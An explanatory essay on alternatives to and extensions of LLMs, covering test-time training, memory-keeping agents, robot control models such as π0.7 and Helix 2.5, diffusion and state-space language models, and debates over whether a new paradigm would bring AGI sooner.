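Test-time training is a limited form of learning after release. The model trains on the examples included in a problem, answers it, and usually discards the changes. CompressARC, which took third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, is an extreme case. It starts with an untrained network for each puzzle, fits it to that puzzle's two or three examples, and solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. Because nothing carries over between puzzles, it has no earlier learning to forget, but it also doesn't improve with practice.

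Google researchers applied the idea to long texts in a design called Titans, which they published around the end of 2024. Alongside ordinary attention, Titans has a small network M that acts as a memory and keeps training while the model reads. For each new token the model produces a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. The memory then changes according to

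M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last term measures how wrong the memory was about the new item and changes the memory's weights to reduce that error. θ sets the size of the change, and α makes old content fade. The full rule also carries over some of the previous change. Suppose the memory is a single number that stands at 2, the new value is 5, the key is 1, θ is 0.1 and nothing fades. The memory moves to 2.6. If it had already stood at 5, it would not have moved. The memory therefore changes more when an item is more surprising.

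Nested learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends this to the whole network. Some parts update every few tokens and others much more rarely, and the slow parts are meant to keep what the fast parts would overwrite. Google built a model called Hope on this principle and reported better results than standard transformers of the same size. Those models were far smaller than commercial LLMs, and remembering a long document is much easier than retaining a year of work. Start-ups are also pursuing this longer-term retention, including Adaption Labs and, according to Radical Ventures, Core Automation.

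### Notes and long context

LLM agents have found a cheaper way to improve during a task. They keep the weights fixed and write things down.

Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent starts each game with no information about it. It tests guesses about the rules by trying a few actions at a time, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent continues from these files. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without changing any weights on the test games.

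Memory of this kind can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its earlier reasoning as it played the benchmark's games. When OpenAI let the model keep that reasoning and condense older material when space ran short, its scores tripled. With these two settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

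ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho, which keeps one growing conversation for each game. It can also have a second program write a working simulation of the game's rules. Tycho tests the simulation against what has happened in the game, then uses it to plan. The simulation is a world model in the usual sense, but an LLM writes it as code within a single session. Tycho completed all the public demonstration games at a cost of $2,986.

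These results weaken the claim that a system has to change its weights to learn something new, but there is still a case for continual learning. An agent can state a game's rules exactly on one page, but no set of notes would teach a beginner what a radiologist has learned from looking at 50,000 scans. Notes also accumulate, and after a year an agent has to find the right one among thousands. Developers can train such experience into the next release, but this works better for knowledge that many customers share than for the habits of a single office.

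### A forecast from July 2025

The author of *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* expected these lines of research to come together very quickly. The post dates from the end of July 2025: a forum comment of 31 July already links to it, and its six-month forecast runs to 1 February 2026. The author gave a probability of about 75% that by then somebody would release a model that

- did not adapt or copy a larger pretrained transformer,
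- came out of work such as HRM, energy-based models or test-time training,
- matched or exceeded GPT-4 in language, and
- had at least 10 to 100 times fewer weights than GPT-4.

The author added that it would probably come from a small laboratory such as Sapient and would advertise continual learning. They argued that if HRM could beat o3-mini on ARC-AGI with 27 million weights, then even a method that lost most of this efficiency advantage at larger scale would be a new paradigm. The author also took the human brain as proof that efficient continual learning is possible, an intuition that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shares.

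Readers were doubtful, and a prediction market on the question stood at 12% and later at 9%. One commenter said that if HRM's designers had known how to apply it to language, they would have done so in the paper. Another said the size condition was weak. GPT-4 was rumoured to have about 1.8 trillion weights, so a model with 180 billion would qualify, and ordinary open LLMs with 70 billion were already about as good as the original GPT-4. The harder condition was that the model had to come from a different line of research. After ARC Prize published its analysis of HRM and GPT-5 did well on agent tests, the author called the specific predictions less likely but stood by the concern about the research as a whole.

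The forecast failed, since no model that met its conditions is known to have appeared by 1 February 2026. The closest candidate came three and a half months later, when Sapient Intelligence (2026) released HRM-Text, a language model with 1 billion weights that runs two stacks of layers in a nested loop. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes training the model from scratch on structured public datasets, and the company says this took up to 1,000 times fewer tokens than leading models used.

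HRM-Text fits much of the description. It descends directly from HRM, comes from the laboratory the post named, and is about 1,800 times smaller than the rumoured size of GPT-4. Sapient calls its performance "competitive", which is a much vaguer claim than matching GPT-4. Sapient also promoted the model for needing little training text, not for an ability to keep learning afterwards.

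## Robot models and new text architectures that mix with language models

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model became famous as a rival to LLMs, but within a year its makers had used the design to build a language model. This kind of mixing is much more common in robotics and text generation. Many robot controllers contain a pretrained language model, and LLM developers have adopted designs that once looked like replacements for the transformer. However, two leading robot companies now train their controllers without starting from a language model.

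### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, an LLM also trained on images, so the VLA begins with some ability to recognize objects such as plates and sinks. *HuGe* (2026) describes a second family, world-action models, whose developers start from a model that predicts video.

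Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe two VLAs from Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco. Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.7 to clean the kitchen:

1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene. The images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints go into a network that Physical Intelligence built from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion weights.
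2. A copy of the same design, trained to plan, writes the next small task in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million weights, reads the large network's internal state and produces the next 50 movements. Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so this covers one second.
4. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, and by then the model has prepared a new set from fresh pictures.

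The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into movements in a few steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. To train it, the developers mix each demonstrated movement a with random noise ω:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network sees the mixture and learns which way to change it. Take one joint that should turn by 4 degrees, and noise of −2. Halfway along, the mixture is 1, and the network should learn that the full path from noise to movement is +6. When the robot is working, π0.7 covers that path in five steps of 1.2, from −2 through −0.8, 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8 to 4.

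This indirect method helps when there is more than one right way to move. If half the people in the training data steer a robot's hand to the left of a cup and the other half steer it to the right, a network that minimises its average error will steer between the two and hit the cup. A network that starts from noise can pass on either side, depending on the random numbers it began with.

VLAs are also trained much like LLMs. Black and colleagues first converted movements into tokens and trained π0.5 to predict the next one, as an LLM does with text. This made training much faster, but generating movements token by token is too slow for a moving robot, so they added the action expert in a second stage.

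Other companies also pair a slow network with a fast one. *Helix*, the first version of humanoid maker Figure's controller, used a slow part to interpret the scene and a fast part to issue movements 200 times a second. Google DeepMind gives the two jobs to separate models. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a vision-language model that talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and checks progress, and a VLA that controls the motors.

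### What the language model contributes

Robot recordings are scarce, and π0.5 was an attempt to train a robot model with few of them. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but these recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, and web material such as captioned images and questions about pictures.

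Black and colleagues then removed parts of the mixture to test what each contributed. Without the data from other robots, performance on household tasks fell sharply. Removing the web data hardly changed that performance, but the robot picked the wrong thing more often when a person asked for a kind of object that the robot recordings had never included. Both versions still began from a pretrained vision-language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that pretraining helps. The results are consistent with web data helping a robot recognise objects and robot data helping it learn to pick them up.

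The team also trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes and tested them in rooms that were not in those recordings. Performance generally rose with the number of homes, and the version with 104 did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms.

Ai and colleagues included bad attempts in the training data for π0.7. A model trained by ordinary imitation would copy the mistakes, so they labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made an error. In use, the robot's prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The data also included attempts by specialist versions of an earlier model, π*0.6, that had practised single tasks by reinforcement learning. π0.7, a general model, matched those specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at the last two.

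People can also teach the robot by talking to it. π0.7 had no training in loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, but a person could talk it through the job step by step. The team could then use those spoken instructions to train the model's planning part so that the robot could do the job alone. In another test, the researchers told the robot to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of how its training data always showed the task. π0.7 followed such instructions much better than earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had learned in training.

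### Results in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were new to it. They report that it consistently put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with most tasks taking two to five minutes. They gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would score about 50%. The π0.7 team tested its model in four unfamiliar kitchens and two bedrooms, using sequences of three to six instructions.

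Figure ran a larger and stricter trial in September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids, running a model called Helix 2.5, tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and succeeded in 56% of attempts. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the same trial, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 attempts and says the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

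Figure's test gave a robot no credit for a partly finished job. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that tidying meant collecting all 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. A robot that picks up each of 14 toys with 96% reliability would collect all of them only about 56% of the time, but it would score 96% with partial credit. Figure's and Physical Intelligence's results therefore can't be ranked against each other.

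Only the homes and objects were unfamiliar to Helix 2.5, which had trained on tidying, folding and bed-making in other places. Even so, if each chore succeeded at the 56% rate, a household that asked for all three would get them all done less than a fifth of the time. Salvador reasonably says that robots are still a substantial distance from dependable housework.

Google's latest robot models cover more kinds of movement, but Parada's announcement doesn't include success rates. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid robot as it walks across a room and puts a watering can on a low shelf, and can tie knots with a five-fingered hand. A smaller version learns to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Parada says the robots still need to move faster.

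### Robot models without a language model

Figure departed from the usual VLA design with Helix 2.5 by starting from random weights and training on Index, its own collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. The previous model, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model. A control model with the same design and task data as Helix 2.5, but not trained on Index, succeeded in only 9% of trials.

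That comparison supports the value of recorded human behaviour, but it doesn't establish that such recordings are a better starting point than a language model, because the control model had neither. The comparison with Helix 02 comes closer to testing this. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data, and it did so across 30 new homes, while Helix 02 had reached that rate in one place where Figure had collected data beforehand. But Figure changed more than the starting weights between the two versions.

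Generalist, another robotics start-up, made the same choice for GEN-1, which it released in April 2026. Its founders had worked on earlier VLAs and world models and considered them "far from perfect". They trained GEN-1 from scratch on half a million hours of recordings, none of them of robots, from devices that people wore while working. The company then added about one hour of robot recordings for each new task.

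| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are the most reliable results here, though the jobs are much narrower than tidying a stranger's living room. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. At that pace, a 99% success rate means about three spoiled boxes an hour, which only some factories could accept. Generalist says some tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

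In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot model with a 30-second memory that issues 100 movements a second. A person puts one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into that memory, and the robot attempts the task immediately, with no change to the model's weights. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of demonstrations for each task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

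LLMs do the same thing with examples in a prompt, an ability that became prominent with GPT-3. Generalist did not train its model to do this and offers only hypotheses about why the ability appeared. One is that physical work involves many repeated cycles, so a model that predicts the next action learns to continue whatever pattern it has just seen.

GEN-1 and Helix 2.5 don't use a language model's weights, but their developers follow much of the same method. They collect as much data on human behaviour as they can, train one large network on it, and adapt that network with a small amount of extra data. Generalist judges GEN-1.5 during training by how well it predicts the next action. The company also adapted "paged attention", a memory management technique developed for serving LLMs.

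Figure claims that Index gains about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to 华尔街见闻. At that rate, it would gain some 50,000 hours a day. It would match the half-million hours used for GEN-1 in ten days, and the 400 hours of housework used for π0.5 in about 12 minutes. If the recordings prove as useful as Figure's trial suggests, robotics may have found a data source comparable to the internet text used to train language models.

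### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun expects JEPA to overtake all VLAs. In the video *Yann LeCun's $1B Bet Against LLMs*, he says that VLAs are "doomed" and "basically don't work really well". His argument extends his case against LLMs. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, quotes him as saying that systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". A VLA is trained to copy a demonstrator's actions and doesn't have to predict what its own actions will cause.

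In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University considers picking up a cup, which involves geometry, motion and contact, much more complex than predicting the next word. But he thinks some advances behind chatbots can help build a robot's brain.

Ai and colleagues, who build VLAs, concede part of the criticism. They write that earlier models could not solve new tasks and often struggled even with instructions from their own training data. They attribute this to the way those models used their data, and they built π0.7 to address it. When they moved π0.7 to a heavier robot with longer arms, one that had never folded laundry in training, it folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

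On present evidence, VLAs work considerably better than JEPA, the alternative LeCun prefers. The same video shows π0.7 peeling a courgette and describes JEPA's demonstrated abilities as significantly behind. V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan one action, whereas π0.7 can work with a delay of at most about a quarter of a second. However, V-JEPA 2 learned from far less robot data, and nobody has trained a JEPA controller on recordings comparable to π0.7's, so how well one could perform is unknown.

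LeCun has a stronger case on a narrower point. Judging by Helix 2.5 and GEN-1, robots lacked experience of physical action, and a vision-language model supplies little of that. But the companies that built these models supplied it by training robots to imitate people on a larger scale, without the explicit prediction of consequences that LeCun recommends.

The two sides have also borrowed from each other. Before π0.7 acts, a second network can draw a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, with the fridge door open and the gripper on its handle, and the robot works towards that picture. Physical Intelligence calls this network a world model and built it from BAGEL, an open image generator. The pictures made the robot better at following unusual instructions. Meta, for its part, connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, according to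 the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

### Text that starts as noise

The method that π0.7 uses for movements can also produce text. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at once, whereas an ordinary LLM writes one token at a time from left to right. To train one, developers hide a random share of the words in a text, from a few to nearly all, and the network learns to restore them.

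Suppose the model has to write four words about a cat at its bowl:

| Pass | Text so far |
|---|---|
| Start | ___ ___ ___ ___ |
| 1 | The cat ___ ___ |
| 2 | The cat drank ___ |
| 3 | The cat drank milk |

On the first pass, the model calculates probabilities for all four positions and keeps the two most probable words. The last two words are harder because they depend on each other. If "drank" and "ate" are equally likely in the third position, and "milk" and "fish" in the fourth, choosing both words at once would produce "drank fish" or "ate milk" half the time. The model therefore fills in one word and recalculates the probabilities before choosing the other. Some versions can also blank out and replace words they have already written.

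Three passes instead of four is a small reduction, but a model that could write 1,000 tokens in 100 passes would need a tenth as many passes as one that writes a single token per pass. Radical Ventures reports that supporters of the approach promise that it will cut delays by orders of magnitude, and names Inception Labs as one company pursuing it.

Inception released its first Mercury models, which write computer code, in 2025. The company measured the smaller model at 1,109 tokens a second and the larger at 737 on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It said they were up to ten times as fast as other companies' fast models, with similar quality. Those other models were small, cheap LLMs, not the best ones of the time.

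In May 2025, Google DeepMind showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that generates text by diffusion. It produced 1,479 tokens a second and roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest LLMs, on several programming tests. But it scored only 40.4% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 56.5% for Flash-Lite. The leading models have improved greatly since then, and no developer has said that its leading model generates text by diffusion.

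A fast model is clearly useful in an editor that completes code as a programmer types. The advantage is less clear for long reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. For example, a model can't fill in the tenth line of a calculation until it has worked out the ninth.

### A memory that does not grow

State-space models such as Mamba keep the left-to-right order and change how a model remembers. For every token it has read, a transformer stores two lists of numbers in each attention layer, and it consults the whole store whenever it writes another token. A state-space model keeps one block of numbers and updates it:

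hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

where h is the memory, x is the new token in numerical form, a sets how much of the old memory survives and b sets how much of the token gets in. Take a memory of a single number, with a at 0.5 and b at 1. If the inputs are 4, 0, 0 and 8, the memory goes to 4, 2, 1 and 8.5. By then only 0.5 remains of the first input. Mamba improves on this by choosing a and b afresh for each token. It could set a to 1 and b to 0 for the two zeros, and the 4 would survive untouched.

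The saving grows with the length of the text. The figures below are for a hypothetical transformer that stores 100 kilobytes per token and a hypothetical state-space model whose memory takes 50 megabytes.

| Length of text | Transformer's store | State-space memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 GB | 0.05 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 10 GB | 0.05 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 100 GB | 0.05 GB |

A state-space model's fixed-size memory has to lose some information. If a contract gives a bank account number on page 3 and someone asks for it on page 400, a transformer can look back at the exact digits. A state-space model can retrieve them only if its memory kept them through the 397 pages in between, before any question showed that they were needed.

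Models that mix state-space and attention layers get most of the benefits of both. The state-space layers keep track of the general context with little computation, and a few attention layers look up exact details. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released one such hybrid, Jamba, in March 2024, in which one of every eight layers uses attention. In late 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 used nine Mamba layers for each attention layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a related kind of fixed-size memory. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in 2026, also mixes Mamba and attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how common hybrids are among the most capable models.

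π0.7 addresses a similar memory problem in robots with a similar method. It compresses up to six past frames from each camera into the same number of tokens as a single frame, so a longer memory doesn't slow the robot down.

### How an alternative becomes a component

Mamba's history illustrates how a large lab comes to adopt an outside idea. The paper that introduced Mamba in December 2023 tested models with up to 2.8 billion weights, a size at which many designs look promising. Later models that used it were much larger, with 52 billion weights in Jamba and 550 billion in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each model reduced the risk for the developers of the next. The companies with the most to spend on a new kind of layer have good reason to let others test it first, because a failure could waste a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

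A new component is easiest to adopt when it requires few changes to the rest of the system. An engineer can replace attention layers with Mamba layers and keep the same training text, next-token objective, chips and most of the software. Lock-in therefore hardly affects a replacement component, although it holds back wholly new approaches. Developers added reinforcement learning to LLMs in a similar way, as an extra stage after pretraining.

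Language models have only partly adopted diffusion, because it changes the training objective and the way the model writes. Google's experiment shows that a large lab will look into such a method early, so a start-up like Inception can't rely much on the Radical partners' view that big labs are unlikely to pursue it. If diffusion models matched the best LLMs in quality, a lab with far more chips and customers than Inception could train its own.

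Robotics start-ups depend on the large labs in another way. Physical Intelligence's models get their language and vision abilities from a model that Google gives away, so each improvement in open LLMs can improve the company's robots at little cost. Physical Intelligence also sells its models the way LLM companies do. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October through which customers upload recordings from their own robots, tune the company's latest models and run them over the internet. Google competes with it directly, using robot models developed from Gemini.

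Ineffable Intelligence's approach of training agents without human data can't be added to an LLM as a component, because an LLM consists of what it learned from human data. The agents would have to replace the LLM or be used alongside it.

### Counting the routes

Radical Ventures lists world models, recursive self-improvement, reinforcement learning, continual learning, diffusion and energy-based models as six separate paradigms. π0.7 is hard to place on such a list:

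| Part of π0.7 | Approach it comes from |
|---|---|
| Main network, built from Gemma 3 | LLMs |
| Action expert that starts from noise | Diffusion |
| Generator of pictures of the near future | World models |
| Recordings of specialists that practised single tasks | Reinforcement learning |

Someone counting research programmes could enter this one model under four headings and mistake it for four independent attempts. They could then overestimate the chance that some alternative will work. Suppose three approaches each have a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. If all three depend on the same unproven ingredient, it could be as low as 20%.

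Generalist's models and Helix 2.5 are more clearly a separate route from language models than π0.7 is, because they would not lose a source of data or starting weights if language models stopped improving. They would still be held back if large networks trained by imitation turned out to have a limit, as LeCun expects, because their developers rely on that approach just as the LLM companies do.

Counts can also understate an idea's importance. State-space models were a keyword in only about one in 500 of the 2025 conference papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted, but by 2026 they were part of the architecture of a 550-billion-weight LLM. A list of companies that avoid LLMs would not include this use.

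## Whether other routes bring general intelligence sooner

An alternative to LLMs could bring AGI closer by reaching it before LLMs do, or by succeeding if they fall short. How much difference this makes depends on how likely LLMs are to get there unaided, and on how long a new method takes to develop from a promising paper into a working system. Informed people disagree about both, and their forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to about 2050.

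### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain why Google DeepMind plans on the assumption that today's paradigm will last. By AGI they mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible by 2030. They make three claims against the objection that progress will hit a wall:

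1. More computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far. The computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. The amount needed to reach a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at such rates until 2030.
3. Their growth will keep making AI more capable.

If both trends in the first claim continued for five more years, the largest runs would use about 1,000 times as much computation, and each unit of computation would achieve as much as about 180 units do with 2025's methods. Together, these gains would be equivalent to using 185,000 times as much computation with 2025's methods.

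For the second claim, Shah and colleagues rely on a study of four possible limits: electricity, chips, data, and the minimum time a calculation takes to pass through a large network. The study found that none should prevent a training run in 2030 that uses 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did. Such a run would need a data-centre campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts. Whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for that is less certain, but wages make up more than half of the world's output, so the reward for automating work is very large.

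Three more claims answer the objection that a new paradigm will replace the present one:

4. The current paradigm has a first-mover advantage. Companies have bought hardware for it, and millions of people have learned its skills.
5. As long as it delivers progress, investors have less reason to fund rivals, which are riskier, take longer to pay off and could make existing data centres worthless.
6. No rival shows anything like the same promise.

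Shah and colleagues concede a counterargument to the fifth claim. If frontier training keeps getting more expensive, a cheaper method that achieves the same results becomes more attractive.

### What investors have done since

They expected the current paradigm, LLMs, to keep attracting the vast majority of research investment, and it has. Frontier labs have raised between 81% and 91% of the combined funding of frontier labs and neolabs, depending on which of two counts of neolab funding is used.

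The fifth claim looks weaker as an explanation of incentives. Neolabs raised roughly $26 billion in two recent quarters, while LLMs were improving very quickly. If progress in LLMs discouraged investment in other methods, they should have raised much less. The counterargument fits better, since many founders chose another method partly because they could not afford to compete on chips. The success of LLMs may also have helped the neolabs by persuading investors that AGI is possible and very valuable.

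Large language models have a first-mover advantage, but most alternatives share in it because they run on the same GPUs and need the same engineers. The main difficulty for their developers is getting enough chips. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. They earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers.

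The sixth claim still holds. Robot models trained without a language model fold boxes better than any chatbot could, but no alternative performs nearly as well as LLMs across a wide range of tasks.

However, Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm so broadly that these claims give little reason to favour LLMs in particular. Their definition covers any approach that uses large amounts of computation and data for learning and search. Their two main examples are LLMs and the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. Their examples of rival approaches are programs that barely learn and digital copies of human brains. By this definition, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence both work within the current paradigm. All six claims could be true even if the first AGI were an agent trained without any human text.

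### The doubts of three quarters of researchers

A survey published a month earlier seems to point the other way. A panel of 24 researchers surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, issued by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). As van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, and just over half were in North America.

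The survey question covered all current AI approaches, but The Decoder reported the result as a judgment on LLMs, under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A respondent who answered "unlikely" may have been just as doubtful about world models, so the result is poor evidence that researchers favoured any of the alternatives.

"Scaling" is ambiguous too. Some respondents may have taken it to mean making the same models larger. Much of the progress since then has come from training methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as scaling a current approach.

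Most respondents also worked outside the companies that are scaling up models, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. They may still be right, and university researchers have less financial stake in the answer, but few people in the sample had seen the newest models.

The biggest problem with using the survey in late 2026 is its age. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared published forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than the general public but still underestimated progress. AI company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The survey's respondents answered in early 2025, before LLMs had proved famous conjectures, and some would probably answer differently now.

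Some of their reasons have held up better than others. According to The Decoder, the panel said current systems were weak at long-term planning, continual learning, remembering past events, causal reasoning and dealing with the real world. LLM agents now plan and carry out software jobs that would take a person a day or more, so the objection about planning is much weaker than it was. Developers have found ways around the lack of continual learning, such as notes and longer contexts, but have not solved it. Physical tasks also remain hard.

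### How far away a new paradigm might be

Suppose the doubters are right and LLMs can never become AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that AGI could still be close. Alexander thinks it depends on how different the new paradigm has to be, and arranges past discoveries as a family tree to show this:

| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
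| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer and LLMs |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback |
| 2024 | Reasoning in long chains of steps |

Claude and ChatGPT are both built on every discovery in the table. AGI might diverge from this sequence earlier, but Alexander expects it to use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably use deep learning too. Even LeCun would diverge only at the transformer. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, would diverge earlier and combine deep learning with something else.

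To estimate how long the next big discovery will take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. A simple formula that gives figures very close to Alexander's is

P = t / (T + t)

where T is the number of years since the last discovery of that size and P is the chance of another within t years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of an equally large advance within three years is therefore 3/12, or 25%, and it reaches 50% after nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old, the 25% point comes after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should still see a 25% chance of it within three to five years.

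The rule is crude. In 1977, ten years after the second discovery in the table, it would have given even odds of a third by 1987, but the third did not come until 2010. Alexander replies that AI now has far more researchers than before, and that AI itself will soon help them.

A larger problem is that a new paradigm would lead to AGI only if it is the one AGI needs and someone makes it work at scale. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met within the same three years, the original 25% chance falls to about 6%.

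Alexander argues that a new method could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power that now exists. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, notes that in 2018 almost nobody would have believed that an obscure method for predicting text would pass doctoral exams and win mathematical olympiads within seven years. A sceptic about near-term AGI concluded from the same history that the next paradigm would probably also need more than seven years, since seven years of very fast progress had not produced AGI. The history supports both of them, because it shows how much a method can improve in seven years but not how much improvement AGI requires.

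Alexander also argues that the large labs have no reason to bet on other approaches while LLMs keep improving with scale. On this view, if LLMs stalled, the labs would spend a few months trying the many proposals they already have, and progress would resume from where it stopped. Their quick adoption of Mamba layers and reinforcement learning supports this argument. But the labs already want continual learning, and years of effort have not produced a dependable method. A few months would be enough only if a good solution already existed and just needed to be scaled up.

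### A simple core and a small team

Byrnes also expects a new paradigm, but he doubts that a large lab will smoothly take it over. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. Developers try to make up for this with huge amounts of computation and engineering, which Byrnes argues will never be enough.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, most with a similar structure of about six layers. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body, so the instructions for the brain's learning method cannot be very long. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to this design. He takes the cortex as proof that a far better learning method exists and that nobody has found it yet.

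In 2025 Byrnes made some striking estimates of what would follow its discovery:

- **Computation:** about one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022.
- **Research:** getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. A well-known forecast based on LLMs, AI 2027, puts the figure in the millions.
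- **Time:** the same step would take two years at most, and a single training run might cover it.

A small team could therefore produce superintelligence in a world that looks much like today's. Byrnes guessed that the new paradigm would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes explains the short final step by comparing the new paradigm to AlphaZero. An LLM gets much of its ability by imitating people, so it reaches a useful level quickly, but going beyond that level is harder. AlphaZero learned from scratch. Most of the work went into making it as good as a skilled player, and the same method then made it better than any human player with little extra effort. He expects a brain-like system to look useless until its designers have nearly finished.

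Since then LLMs have done better than he expected. In an interview in early 2026 he dropped the word "plateau" and said that LLMs would never match a human brain on some abilities. This claim is easier to defend than his earlier one, but it is also harder to test.

### Replies to Byrnes

The most detailed reply came from a critic who doesn't assume that LLMs will lead to superintelligence. The critic wrote that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of an LLM, yet thousands of people have spent years getting LLMs to their present level. The critic added that the first version of a brain-like method would be inefficient, and that somebody with a large data centre could use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card.

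Developers could also combine the new method with imitation. In Go, programs that copied human play and used human rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players before self-play overtook them. A brain-like system could likewise start with human text or work alongside an LLM. It would then be useful well before it was complete, which would give the public and the large labs some warning.

Byrnes answered that imitation would get in the way of learning. In his example, when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she says "huh?" and works out what he meant. She would learn less if she automatically repeated his words in similar situations. The critic replied that LLMs apply what they learn from other people's code to new problems, so imitation can lead to more than repetition. The record supports the critic on this point, since nearly every successful system so far began with human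 examples. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are exceptions, but they come from a very favourable domain.

Researchers copying the brain's method might see no gains until they have the last part. Another objection to this is that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part must have been useful when it appeared, and rediscovering the parts should bring gradual gains. But a copy of a steam engine may do nothing until its last piece is in place, even though earlier, cruder engines all worked.

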